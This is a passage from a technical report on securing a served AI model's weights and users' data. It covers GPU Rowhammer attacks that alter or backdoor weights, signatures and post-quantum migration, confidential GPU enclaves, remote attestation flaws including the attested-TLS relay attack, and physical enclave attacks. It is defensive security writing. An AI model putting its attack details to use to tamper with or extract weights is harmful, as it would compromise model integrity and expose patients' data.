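| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 0.10% |

The models chose among 1,000 categories, so random guessing would score 0.1 percent. With one of the bits, the average loss of accuracy exceeded 99 percent within eight attempts, or about five minutes. Two other bits the researchers tried fell in the less important digits of a weight and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

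This sabotage is fairly crude, and the owner would probably notice that the model had become useless. But Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that used bit flips in ordinary computer memory to plant backdoors, which would be much harder to notice.

Turning on error correction would have stopped the GPUHammer attack, because it repairs single flipped bits. On the A6000, error correction used about 6.5 percent of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 percent. NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence.

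A year later that defence failed. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a more intense way to hammer the same kind of card, which raised the number of bit flips per gigabyte from 16 to more than 114,000. The card's error correction can fix one wrong bit in a group of 16 bytes and detect two, but three can go undetected. With error correction on, the attack crashed the card about once an hour. After four days of preparation, it also gave an ordinary program full control of the host computer in a few minutes. NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

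The GPUThor researchers did not use the attack to alter weights, but an attacker with full control of the host could try to. They found no bit flips on the cards they tested that use high-bandwidth memory, the type in data-centre cards such as NVIDIA's A100. This is somewhat reassuring for developers of the largest models, though better hammering patterns might still cause flips on those cards.

Giving each customer a whole card prevents one customer from flipping another's bits. It doesn't stop a malicious program already running on the customer's own card, so the hospital company should also keep untested code off the machines that serve its model.

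### Checking a model while it runs

The most direct check is to hash the weights again in the card's memory. The layout in memory may differ from the file, so the company records a new hash immediately after loading a verified model, then repeats the hash at intervals. If the card can hash 10 GB a second, a 40 GB model takes four seconds. The company could spread that work over an hour to avoid interrupting users, but a flipped bit might then go unnoticed for up to an hour.

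Operators can also check the model with less computation by sending it a few fixed questions with known answers. This would catch the damage in the GPUHammer experiment almost immediately, but it would miss a backdoor that activates only when triggered.

Administrators can also watch the card's count of corrected memory errors, since a sudden rise may indicate hammering. GPUThor reports that this count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. The card's replacement of faulty rows is another sign, but it doesn't appear when three flipped bits get past the error correction.

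If a check fails, the company can reload the signed files, as long as it checks their signatures again during the restart. But an attacker with full control of the machine can fake all these results, which is one reason to want evidence signed by the hardware.

### Why signatures depend on public-key cryptography

A signature is useful only if nobody except the company can make it. The company therefore signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and the hospitals check signatures with a matching public key, which can't be used to make them. If one secret key were used for both signing and checking, every hospital would need a copy and could forge signatures.

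A toy version of RSA, a widely used scheme, shows how this works. The company chooses the prime numbers 3 and 11 and multiplies them to get 33. It publishes 33 and the number 3 as its public key. It uses the two primes to calculate its private number, 7. To sign a hash of 4, it computes 4^7 = 16,384 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 16. This remainder is the signature. A hospital checks it by computing 16^3 = 4,096 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the original hash.

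To forge a signature, an attacker would need the private key, 7, and could find it by factoring 33. Anyone can factor 33, but real RSA keys commonly use a number about 617 digits long. Other signature schemes rely on different hard problems. One such scheme is ECDSA, which *Sentry* (2025) gives as an example of an algorithm that Sigstore can use to sign a model's hash. If someone found a fast way to solve the problem behind a scheme, they could calculate the company's private key and sign a tampered model in its name.

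In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company had discovered flaws in part of the cryptography that internet security relies on, while testing models it had not yet released. The flaws come from the mathematics itself, so they were there long before anyone noticed them. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

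The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so nobody can tell from the statement whether the weaknesses affect RSA, ECDSA or any other signature scheme.

They did say that the findings don't affect the *post-quantum* standards from NIST, the US standards institute. NIST chose these algorithms to withstand future quantum computers, and they rely on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and to finish critical systems earlier. Three days before, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, had supported the US government's call for a faster move.

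The company should choose a post-quantum signature scheme that is a finished NIST standard, such as ML-DSA, because the "post-quantum" label doesn't guarantee that a scheme is safe. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using an AI model had significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system was using. An ML-DSA signature is 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for a common form of ECDSA, but the difference hardly matters for a 140 GB model.

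Changing the algorithm takes more work than making new signatures. The signing tool, the certificates and every serving machine must support the new algorithm, or machines that refuse models they can't verify will refuse genuine ones. The company can attach both an old and a new signature during the changeover. But once the serving machines support the new algorithm, they should require the new signature, because an attacker who breaks the weaker algorithm can fool any machine that accepts either one.

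## Running a model inside a secure enclave

Signatures and encrypted disks protect a model until a server loads it, and an enclave protects it after that. Because the hospital company rents its machines, the enclave has to keep out the cloud provider's administrators and anyone who has broken into the provider's systems.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide from an AI security company and an AI developer, assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the operating system, the network and the storage. This attacker can still switch the machine off, because an enclave protects secrecy and integrity but can't keep a service running. An enclave also can't fix a bad model, so a backdoor works just as well inside one.

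Homomorphic encryption would, in principle, let a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that it was not yet practical for AI models. The weights and letters therefore have to be unencrypted somewhere, and an enclave limits where they exist in that form.

### One patient letter, from arrival to reply

The hospital company would probably use a *confidential virtual machine*, an enclave that holds a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that it never gives to the *hypervisor*, the provider's program for running virtual machines. Most of the model's computation runs on a GPU, a separate chip with its own memory, which also needs protection. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential mode that provides it.

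At start-up, the confidential virtual machine fetches the encrypted weights, gets their key after passing attestation, and moves the weights into the GPU's memory. A letter then goes through six steps:

1. The hospital's software encrypts the letter so that only the enclave can decrypt it. The provider's equipment passes the encrypted letter along.
2. The confidential virtual machine decrypts the letter and splits it into tokens.
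3. It encrypts the tokens with a key that it agreed with the GPU at start-up, and puts them in a *staging buffer*, an area of ordinary memory that the provider can read.
4. The GPU copies the tokens from the buffer, decrypts them and runs the model.
5. The GPU encrypts the tokens of the summary and sends them back through a staging buffer.
6. The confidential virtual machine decrypts the summary, encrypts it for the hospital and sends it.

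*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the data takes this indirect route because the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory. The virtual machine and the GPU also count their messages, so a provider who records an encrypted message and resends it only causes an error.

| Place | Letter and summary | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Network and provider's disks | Encrypted | Encrypted |
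| Inside the processor | Plain | Plain while loading |
| The virtual machine's memory chips | Encrypted | Encrypted while loading |
| Staging buffer | Encrypted | Encrypted while loading |
| GPU memory | Plain | Plain |

A firewall in the GPU blocks the provider from reading the GPU's memory, but the data there is not encrypted. The memory sits in the same package as the GPU chip, and NVIDIA's design is not meant to stop an attacker who cuts the package open and probes the connections inside.

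Gu and colleagues report that the H100 protects data in GPU memory with access control alone, not encryption. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) describes NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs in the same way. Some descriptions of confidential computing, including *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), incorrectly say that the data is encrypted in GPU memory too.

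### What the company still has to trust

The enclave removes the provider's administrators, operating system and hypervisor from the trusted computing base for secrecy. That base is still large: the processor and the GPU, their firmware, NVIDIA's driver, the virtual machine's operating system, the model-serving software, the key server, and the machine that built all this software. If an attacker exploits a bug in the model-serving software to run code inside the enclave, memory encryption won't protect the letters or the weights.

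Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a small, generic program that only loads and runs a model. It should contain no secrets and as few outside libraries as possible. The same program can then run many models and rarely needs to change.

They also want the hospital, the company and the provider to be able to read the source code. Reading it isn't enough if one of them builds the program alone, because the builder could add a hidden way to copy data out. With a *reproducible build*, anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file, so the others can repeat the build and compare the files.

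### Two ways to include the GPU

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare two designs for bringing an *accelerator*, meaning a GPU or similar AI chip, into the protected system.

An accelerator with native support decrypts incoming data itself, keeps the decrypted data in private memory, turns off debugging tools, and signs evidence about its own state. NVIDIA's confidential mode works this way. In the six steps above, the processor and the GPU each have an enclave, and the processor must decrypt the letter before passing it on.

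Native support could also work with an enclave on the accelerator alone. The accelerator would hold the only key to the letter, and the processor would forward data it couldn't read. This would remove the virtual machine's operating system from the trusted computing base for secrecy, but the accelerator would have to do jobs that normally run on the processor, such as splitting text into tokens.

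The alternative is to attach an ordinary accelerator to an enclave on the processor. Either hardware controls let only the enclave reach the accelerator, or the company treats the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the enclave. This suits chips that have no confidential computing features. But the letters and weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the approach "is not airtight". The accelerator still needs memory protection and a way to disable debugging. A company that rents machines in someone else's building should prefer accelerators with native support where they are available.

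### Protecting letters and protecting weights

A system can protect the users' data, the owner's weights, or both. Each goal means keeping out different parties:

| Party | To protect the letters | To protect the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Keep out | Keep out |
| Company that owns the model | Keep out | Usually has its own copy |
| Hospital | Owns the letters | Keep out |

If the provider's web gateway decrypts each letter before passing it to the enclave, the provider can read the letters, even though the weights are still protected from it. To protect the letters, the hospital has to encrypt them all the way to the enclave. It also needs to know that the program inside doesn't save them, because the company that wrote the program is one of the parties that shouldn't see them. To find out, the hospital must read the source code or rely on someone who has.

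The company has a similar worry about its weights if it installs the model on the hospital's machines. The hospital would then control the hardware, so the enclave would have to keep the hospital's administrators from copying the weights.

Serving a model from an enclave doesn't protect copies kept elsewhere. If the company trained the model outside an enclave, any forgotten checkpoint from training would still be unencrypted. For models that need SL4 or SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either training inside an enclave or destroying the unencrypted copies after encrypting the weights. Even the company's own staff would then have no direct access to the weights.

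The provider takes a risk too. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* notes that the provider can't fully trust its customers' programs to be free of malicious code. An enclave makes such code harder to check for, since the provider can't look inside.

### From Hopper to Rubin

NVIDIA's first GPU generation with a confidential mode was Hopper, which includes the H100. Its early software allowed only one confidential GPU per virtual machine. The H100s that Gu and colleagues tested had 80 GB of memory each, so the hospital company's 140 GB model would not have fit on one. NVIDIA later offered a mode that assigns a whole group of connected Hopper GPUs to one customer, but the links between those GPUs are unencrypted.

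Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts the links between GPUs and lets up to eight of them work together in one confidential virtual machine. The provider can also divide eight GPUs among several customers. Yin and Wang measured 510 GB a second between two GPUs in the same confidential virtual machine, about 45 times as fast as the processor could send data to one of them.

They also found that the provider's software sets up the links and controls where data on them can go, but attestation doesn't yet cover that software or its settings. A customer who uses several GPUs has to trust the provider for this part of the system, while a customer with a single separate GPU does not.

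NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72 in January 2026. According to VentureBeat, the system encrypts every connection among 72 GPUs and 36 processors in one rack. This would help with models that need more than eight GPUs.

The staging buffer may also eventually become unnecessary. Under a scheme called *trusted I/O*, an approved GPU could read the virtual machine's private memory directly. Gu and colleagues expected Blackwell to introduce this, but Yin and Wang wrote in May 2026 that it had not yet reached mainstream software.

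### What researchers could learn about a closed design

NVIDIA publishes few details of its confidential mode, and most of the software is closed, so Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed the H100's design from patents, talks, NVIDIA's open-source driver code and their own experiments.

In one experiment, researchers acted as a hostile provider and tried to read the GPU's control registers, small storage cells that hold its settings and status. They made about 4.2 million reads on an H100 in normal mode and the same number on one in confidential mode. The share that returned values fell from 7.94 percent to 0.02 percent, so the firewall hid nearly all the values that were readable in normal mode. But 1,042 locations still returned values, and without NVIDIA's documentation the researchers couldn't tell what most of them meant.

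They also found that some information about the traffic stays visible. The virtual machine encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but not their headers, so a provider could sometimes guess a command's type from its header. The researchers timed 4,394 memory transfers and found that large ones took noticeably longer than small ones, so timing could also reveal some information. None of this revealed a prompt or any weights.

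Gu and colleagues could not see how one of the GPU's security processors starts up, and NVIDIA's patents conflict with a talk about the H100 on which processor produces the attestation report. They could only speculate about how the GPU protects the programs it runs, because that part of the driver is closed-source. Their study is good evidence that the protections they tested exist, but it can't rule out flaws in the parts they couldn't examine. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

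### How much speed it costs

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reported that confidential mode added less than 7 percent overhead for most typical queries, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. The GPU calculates at nearly full speed in this mode. Most of the delay comes from moving data between the CPU and the GPU, so it is a smaller share of the total time when the GPU has more calculation to do.

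If each GPU loses 7 percent of its output, a service that needed 1,000 GPUs now needs about 1,075 (1,000 ÷ 0.93). If a GPU rents for $3 an hour, the extra 75 cost about $2 million a year.

Newer results vary much more. Yin and Wang measured losses from 1.1 to 27.6 percent on the B300, a Blackwell GPU, depending on the model and workload. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports losses of 1.0 to 7.5 percent for one large model on the same type of GPU.

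| Hardware | Model | Output lost | GPUs to replace 1,000 | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Various, most typical queries | Under 7% | Up to 1,075 | Zhu and colleagues |
| B300 | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% | 1,010–1,081 | NVIDIA |
| B300, default settings | Gemma-4-26B | 27.6% | 1,381 | Yin and Wang |
| Four B200s, tuned | MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.5% | 1,015 | Asad and Grunseid |

Across NVIDIA's 14 test settings, the average loss of speed was about 3.9 percent. Only two settings reached the 98 percent of normal speed in its headline. The loss varied irregularly with *batch size*, the number of requests the GPU handles together. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, it was 2.0 percent at four simultaneous requests, 7.5 percent at 128 and 4.6 percent at 256. With prompts of 8,192 tokens, it never exceeded 3.6 percent.

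Software settings explain much of the variation. Serving programs normally save time by copying the results of one step while they prepare the next. In confidential mode the copies have to queue, so trying to overlap copying with preparation can waste time. When Yin and Wang turned off this overlap for one model on a B300, the loss relative to the fastest non-confidential setting fell from 21 to 9 percent.

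Each instruction to the GPU also takes about 12 microseconds longer, as measured by Asad and Grunseid. The delay adds up when a program sends hundreds of instructions to produce each token. On one GPU with standard software, the loss of speed was 35 to 39 percent. It fell below 1 percent after they patched the software and recorded each step's instructions in advance, so that the GPU could replay them as one package.

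The relative loss in performance can be larger on faster GPUs, because they speed up calculation but not encrypted copying. With the same software and model, a slower Blackwell card lost about 10 percent and the B300 lost 26 percent. Training loses more than well-tuned serving because the GPUs constantly exchange data over encrypted links. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10 to 13 percent on eight GPUs. At that rate, work that needs 1,000 GPUs outside an enclave would need 1,111 to 1,149 inside one.

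Most of these measurements come from companies that sell confidential computing, although Yin and Wang, who work for one of them, published some of the worst figures. The 7 percent estimate is reasonable for a first budget, but the company should test its own model with confidential mode on and off before ordering hardware.

It should also time restarts. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB model into a B300 GPU in confidential mode with the default loader, and 8.4 seconds with one they had redesigned for that mode.

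### Apple, Google and Meta

Large consumer companies already run AI services in environments of this kind, mainly to protect users' data, including from the companies' own staff.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system that the company introduced in 2024 and runs on servers with its own chips. A user's device encrypts each request for a small group of servers after checking their software. The servers delete the data after replying, have no remote login, and can send out only approved kinds of logs. A relay run by another company hides the device's IP address, which makes it hard for an attacker to steer a particular person's requests to a compromised server.

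In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the service would also run on Google Cloud, using Intel TDX and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple treats all the software there, including the provider's firmware and operating system, as part of its trusted computing base, so all of it has to be open to inspection. Apple also keeps a permanent record of the hardware in use. For components that could leak user data if compromised, it requires evidence from security chips made by at least two independent companies, so one dishonest or compromised maker could not defeat this check alone. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over a summer preview.

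Google's Private AI Compute service, introduced in November 2025, runs Gemini models on Google's TPU chips. Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries.

| Service | Hardware | Protects | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's own servers | Apple chips | Requests and replies, from Apple | Every production build, a public log of software hashes, and some source code |
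| Apple on Google Cloud | Intel processors, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs, Google's Titan security chip | The same, from Apple and Google | Apple promises all the software and research access to live servers |
| Google Private AI Compute | Google TPUs | Requests from users' devices, from Google | At launch, a description of the design and an outside firm's review |
| Meta Private Processing | Confidential virtual machines and NVIDIA GPUs | Messages sent to AI features, from Meta and WhatsApp | At launch, Meta promised a third-party log of software hashes and software images for researchers |

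Apple offers the most to inspect. It promises to publish each build of Private Cloud Compute within 90 days of logging its hash, so a build could serve users for almost three months before researchers can examine it. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says that Apple and Google developed open-source software for the host machines in the Google Cloud version so that outsiders can inspect that software too. Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of the controls over how it sets up Private Cloud Compute.

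Apple paid a researcher at the security company Sentry $150,000 for reporting a flaw that could let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, according to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026).

Like Apple on Google Cloud, the hospital company runs its software on someone else's machines. But in its announcement, Apple promises protection only for user data. The hospital company also wants to keep its weights from the provider, so it would need to encrypt them and control who gets the key.

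## Checking an enclave by remote attestation before releasing keys

The hospital company can leave its encrypted weights on the cloud provider's disks, because they are useless without the key. The key is only 32 bytes, so no egress limit would catch its theft, and the company keeps it on a key server outside the provider's control. Before releasing the key, the server uses remote attestation to distinguish a genuine enclave running the right software from a machine that imitates one.

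### From a random number to a decryption key

Suppose a new confidential virtual machine has just started and needs the weights.

1. The virtual machine creates a pair of keys. The private key stays in its encrypted memory.
2. The key server sends a *nonce*, a random number that it uses only once.
3. The virtual machine hashes the nonce together with its public key and passes the hash to the processor.
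4. The processor puts the hash in a report with the measurement, the firmware version, and settings such as whether debugging is on. It signs the report with a key unique to that chip. Engineers call the signed report *evidence*.
5. The key server verifies the signature, then follows a chain of certificates from the chip's key to the manufacturer's root certificate, which the company stored on the server in advance.
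6. The key server compares the measurement with the reference value, checks the firmware version and settings, and recomputes the hash from the nonce and the public key.
7. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the weights' key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. The provider can intercept this message, but only that virtual machine can decrypt it.

The key server should refuse the request in each of these cases (the numbers are invented):

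| Fault | What the key server finds | What could happen without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Old evidence replayed | The hash contains last week's nonce | A thief who once stole an enclave's private key could keep using it |
| Outdated firmware | The chip runs version 8, and the minimum is 10 | An attacker could use a published flaw to read the enclave's memory |
| Changed software | The measurement begins 7be1, and the reference value begins 41c0 | An altered program could copy the weights out |
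| Debug mode on | The measurement matches, but the settings allow debugging | The provider could read the enclave's memory with debugging tools |

Developers can easily get these checks wrong. Before Meta launched Private Processing, its enclave service for WhatsApp, the security company Trail of Bits audited it and found 28 issues, eight of them severe. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the evidence contained no nonce or timestamp, so an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have saved its evidence and keys, run a fake server anywhere, and received users' messages indefinitely.

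The WhatsApp app also used to read the firmware version from the attestation report, where compromised firmware could insert a false version. AMD derives each chip's signing key partly from the firmware version and records that version in the key's certificate, so the app now reads it from there.

Two other flaws let an attacker change what ran in the enclave without changing the measurement. The enclave loaded a configuration file after the processor took the measurement, and one line in that file could make it load a malicious library. The enclave also trusted unmeasured tables in which the hypervisor lists the machine's hardware, so a fake device in those tables could have gained access to protected memory.

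Meta fixed these flaws before launch. Of the 28 issues, it resolved 16 completely and four partially, and deliberately left eight minor ones unresolved. Trail of Bits believes that tests with malicious inputs could have caught many of the 28. The hospital company could test its key server with all four faults in the table before each release and confirm that the server rejects every one.

### Tying the GPU to the processor

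The company needs evidence about the GPU as well as the processor, because the weights end up in the GPU. If the provider attached a GPU with confidential mode off, the provider could read the weights there. The GPU therefore signs its own evidence about its firmware and settings. NVIDIA runs a service that checks this evidence together with the processor's, and the company can wait for the result before releasing the key.

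Two valid reports don't prove that the two chips are connected. The provider could submit evidence from the company's virtual machine and from a properly configured GPU in another rack, while the virtual machine sends the weights to an unprotected GPU. Using the same nonce for both reports wouldn't prevent this, since the provider can forward a nonce to any machine.

Having the virtual machine check its own GPU is safer. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes how its virtual machines do this while starting. They request the GPU's evidence, compare it with NVIDIA's reference values, and shut down if anything differs. The driver then sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU, which must be the one that signed the evidence. The measurement covers the software that does this check, so the key server can also confirm from the processor's evidence that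 the virtual machine won't use a GPU that fails the check.

### Where the reference value comes from

The company can calculate a reference value by building its own software and hashing the result. But the hospital can't tell from the measurement alone whether the program deletes patient letters or saves them, so it needs a reproducible build that ties the measurement to source code someone has read.

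Reproducibility is easy to lose, because compilers and packaging tools often include the build time in their output, which changes the hash. If a hospital rebuilt the program and got a different measurement, it could not tell whether a harmless timestamp or a hidden change had caused the difference.

Reproducing a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, is difficult, and Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress but had not fully achieved it. Meta also records the hashes of its software in a public log run by Cloudflare, and the WhatsApp app rejects servers whose software isn't in the log. Meta therefore can't give one user a special version without leaving a public record. Researchers can examine the programs, but Meta keeps the models and system prompts private.

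Reference values also have to expire, to prevent rollbacks to software with known bugs. Meta's approvals for its virtual machine images expire after a few weeks, and its approvals for models expire after a few months. Meta also publishes a list of withdrawn software every three hours.

Anyone who can add to the list of reference values can authorise a program to receive the weights, so changes to the list need two-person approval, like changes to egress limits.

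### What can change after launch

Remote attestation lets the owner verify the *initial* state of a program, as Köpsell, Ruzhanskiy and colleagues (2025) put it. If an attacker later uses a bug to insert code into the enclave's memory, the processor will still sign the original measurement, so asking for new evidence every minute wouldn't reveal the attack.

New evidence is more useful for detecting some other changes:

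| Change after launch | Would new evidence reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The provider restarts the machine with different software | Yes, the measurement changes |
| The manufacturer announces a flaw in the firmware | Yes, once the company raises the minimum version |
| The serving program loads a new adapter | Only if the enclave records what it loads |
| An attacker inserts code into memory through a bug | Usually not |

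Recording what an enclave loads is one form of *runtime attestation*. Some hardware provides a special register for this, a small storage cell that software can add to but can't overwrite. When the enclave loads a file, it hashes the file, and the hardware updates the register:

new value = hash(old value followed by the file's hash)

The enclave also keeps a list of the files. A checker recalculates the register's value from the list and compares it with the value in the signed evidence. If someone deletes a file from the list, the two values won't match.

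Runtime attestation shows which files the enclave recorded and in what order, but not code that an attacker writes straight into memory. An attacker who takes over the recording program can't erase earlier entries but can stop it from adding new ones. The term "runtime attestation" can therefore suggest more than the method provides, and a buyer should ask exactly what the enclave measures after launch.

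NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't slow individual requests. That suits key release, which also happens at start-up, but a hospital that sends letters for months should check more often. Meta creates new attestation evidence for every session and regularly restarts its virtual machines. The hospital company could do the same, and check again after a firmware warning or a GPU reset. A restart also removes malicious code that exists only in memory, though the attacker may get back in through the same bug.

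An enclave that fails a later check still has any key it received earlier. The hospital can stop sending letters, and the company can ask the provider to shut the machine down. If an attacker has already copied the weights, encrypting them with a new key won't protect that copy.

### The right software on the wrong machine

The hospital has to attest the enclave over a network. Most secure internet connections use a protocol called *TLS*. In its opening *handshake*, the two computers agree on a secret for encrypting their messages, and the server presents a certificate that proves its name. *Attested TLS* adds the enclave's evidence to the handshake.

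Intel's RA-TLS and a proposed internet standard, both analysed in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026), send attestation evidence in place of the ordinary certificate. The evidence identifies the software but not whose machine it is running on, so an attacker can divert the connection to another server.

Suppose the hospital connects to the company's server in Frankfurt, and someone who controls part of the network redirects the connection to a machine in the attacker's building. That machine has a genuine AMD processor and runs the same published software, so its evidence is real and passes every check. The attacker could also start a copy of the company's virtual machine on their own hardware and ask the key server for the weights' key.

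Diversion alone doesn't expose the letters, because the attacker's machine is also running an enclave. *TEE Anchor* (2026) treats diversion as a threat only if the connection reaches a machine where physical attacks are feasible. But an attacker who can choose the machine will presumably choose one they can open up and tamper with.

The hospital should therefore require an ordinary certificate as well, and the key server should release keys only to chips on an approved list. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines. A company that rents its machines may find such a list harder to get. If the cloud provider supplies the list, the company must trust the provider not to include a machine that an attacker controls.

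### Seven ways to tie evidence to a connection

In a *relay* attack, the attacker sits between the hospital and a genuine enclave, obtains the enclave's evidence, and presents it as their own. The hospital then encrypts its letters for the attacker. To prevent this, the evidence must contain something that ties it to one connection.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested seven ways to do this, all of which send the evidence during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a simplified model of a protocol for possible attacks, and assumed that the designers had already fixed the diversion problem. None of the seven methods prevented relay attacks.

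| What the evidence contains | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| The random number that the client sends in every TLS handshake | Meta's earlier design |
| A separate nonce for attestation | None named |
| A value calculated from the client's opening message | None named |
| The server's public key | None named |
| The separate nonce and the value from the opening message | None named |
| The separate nonce and the server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated design |
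| The separate nonce, the server's public key and the value from the opening message | An earlier draft internet standard |

If the evidence contains only the client's random number, an attacker can forward that number to a genuine enclave and pass back the evidence it returns. Including the server's public key in the evidence makes this attack much harder, because the attacker also needs the matching private key, which should never leave the enclave.

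All seven methods leave out the secret that the two computers agree on in the handshake. A simplified version of the usual calculation shows why this matters. Each computer chooses a private number, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23, and sends the remainder. It then raises the number it receives to the power of its own private number, divides by 23 again, and keeps the remainder.

Suppose the hospital chooses 6 and sends 8, while the enclave chooses 15 and sends 19. If they are connected directly, both calculate the secret 2. An attacker between them chooses 13 and sends 21 to both. The attacker now shares the secret 18 with the hospital and the secret 7 with the enclave.

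If the enclave puts a value calculated from its secret into the evidence, the hospital will notice the attack, because a value based on 7 won't match one based on 18. Real connections use numbers so large that an attacker can't find the private ones by trial and error.

The computers finish calculating the keys for the actual data only at the end of the handshake. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, therefore urge developers to send evidence afterwards. The connection is then open before the hospital has checked the enclave, so the hospital's software must hold back the letters until the check succeeds. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a system that holds data back with a gate on the client's computer, which queues outgoing data and drops it if attestation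 fails.

### How serious the relay attack is

The attack on Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. It affected versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on AMD and Intel hardware, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw.

The Cocos AI developers accepted the finding. But Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina point out in *TLS and TEEs* that the attacker must break the enclave's memory isolation as well as intercept the connection. Cocos AI also creates a new key for every connection, so the attacker would have to steal it while the client waits. Someone who can do that could probably read the letters from the enclave's memory anyway.

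Sardar and colleagues reply that a private key can leak without physical access, for example through a software bug or a faulty random number generator. They cite a flaw that made some AMD processors report success while returning numbers that weren't random enough. An attacker who can predict a key doesn't need to read the enclave's memory. So the relay attack is a good reason to change the protocol, but systems that include the server's public key are less exposed than the headlines suggested.

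The researchers' list of 14 published security records also overstates the number of separate flaws, because three of them describe the same Cocos AI problem. Some of the later records describe simpler mistakes. For example, one version of Cocos AI could accept AMD evidence even when the field that should tie it to the connection was empty.

Developers and standards groups responded in different ways:

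| Organisation | Response |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Published a warning in March 2026 and planned to tie evidence to the handshake's secret |
| Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group | Archived its vulnerable code in July |
| Edgeless Systems | Published a warning in July, but Contrast was still vulnerable in September, according to the researchers |
| Privasys | Moved to attestation after the handshake in September |
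| Meta | Added the server's public key to the evidence, but the researchers still considered the design vulnerable in September |

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, has a working group on attested connections. According to Sardar (2026), this is the first IETF working group whose charter requires formal analysis, the kind of mathematical checking that ProVerif does. Trail of Bits did not use formal analysis when it audited Meta's system, and it did not find the relay attack.

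One vulnerable draft standard was withdrawn in July. IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* shows that in September the group had adopted only a document on goals and uses. The group was still discussing proposals for attestation during the handshake and after it, so a company that builds an attested connection now may have to change it later.

*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, by Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, argues that the researchers broke a protocol design, not the hardware or attestation itself. That seems right. In the key-release steps above, an attacker who only forwards messages gains nothing, because the key server encrypts the key to the weights with the public key in the evidence. But those steps still depend on the enclave keeping its private key secret.

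### Known code can still be unsafe

If every check succeeds, the hospital knows which program will receive its letters but not whether that program is safe. Like a valid signature, a matching measurement doesn't rule out a bug or a poisoned model.

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, describe this limit as the difference between code identity and "benignity". They built a small enclave program that passes requests to language models, with a trusted path of 851 lines of code. In a pilot test, they planted ten violations of its security rules and asked two AI coding agents to find them. One found eight and the other all ten.

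The hospital company's enclave is much harder to review because it includes a whole operating system. The Linux kernel alone has tens of millions of lines of code. Reviewers can focus on the parts that handle letters and keys, but a flaw elsewhere in the kernel could still expose both.

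## Judging how enclaves stand up to attack

Attestation is useful only if the processor keeps the enclave's memory private and reports the enclave's measurement correctly. Since October 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken one or both of these protections on Intel and AMD processors, sometimes on machines with every available security update.

All of these attacks require control of the server's software, which a cloud provider's administrators already have. Some also require someone to open the server and insert a small circuit board next to the memory. In the table, DDR4 is the older generation of server memory, DDR5 is the current one, and SGX is an Intel enclave that holds a single program.

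| Attack | Access | Equipment | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical, DDR4 | About $1,000 | Extracted a key that can forge Intel SGX attestation | None from Intel, which calls it out of scope |
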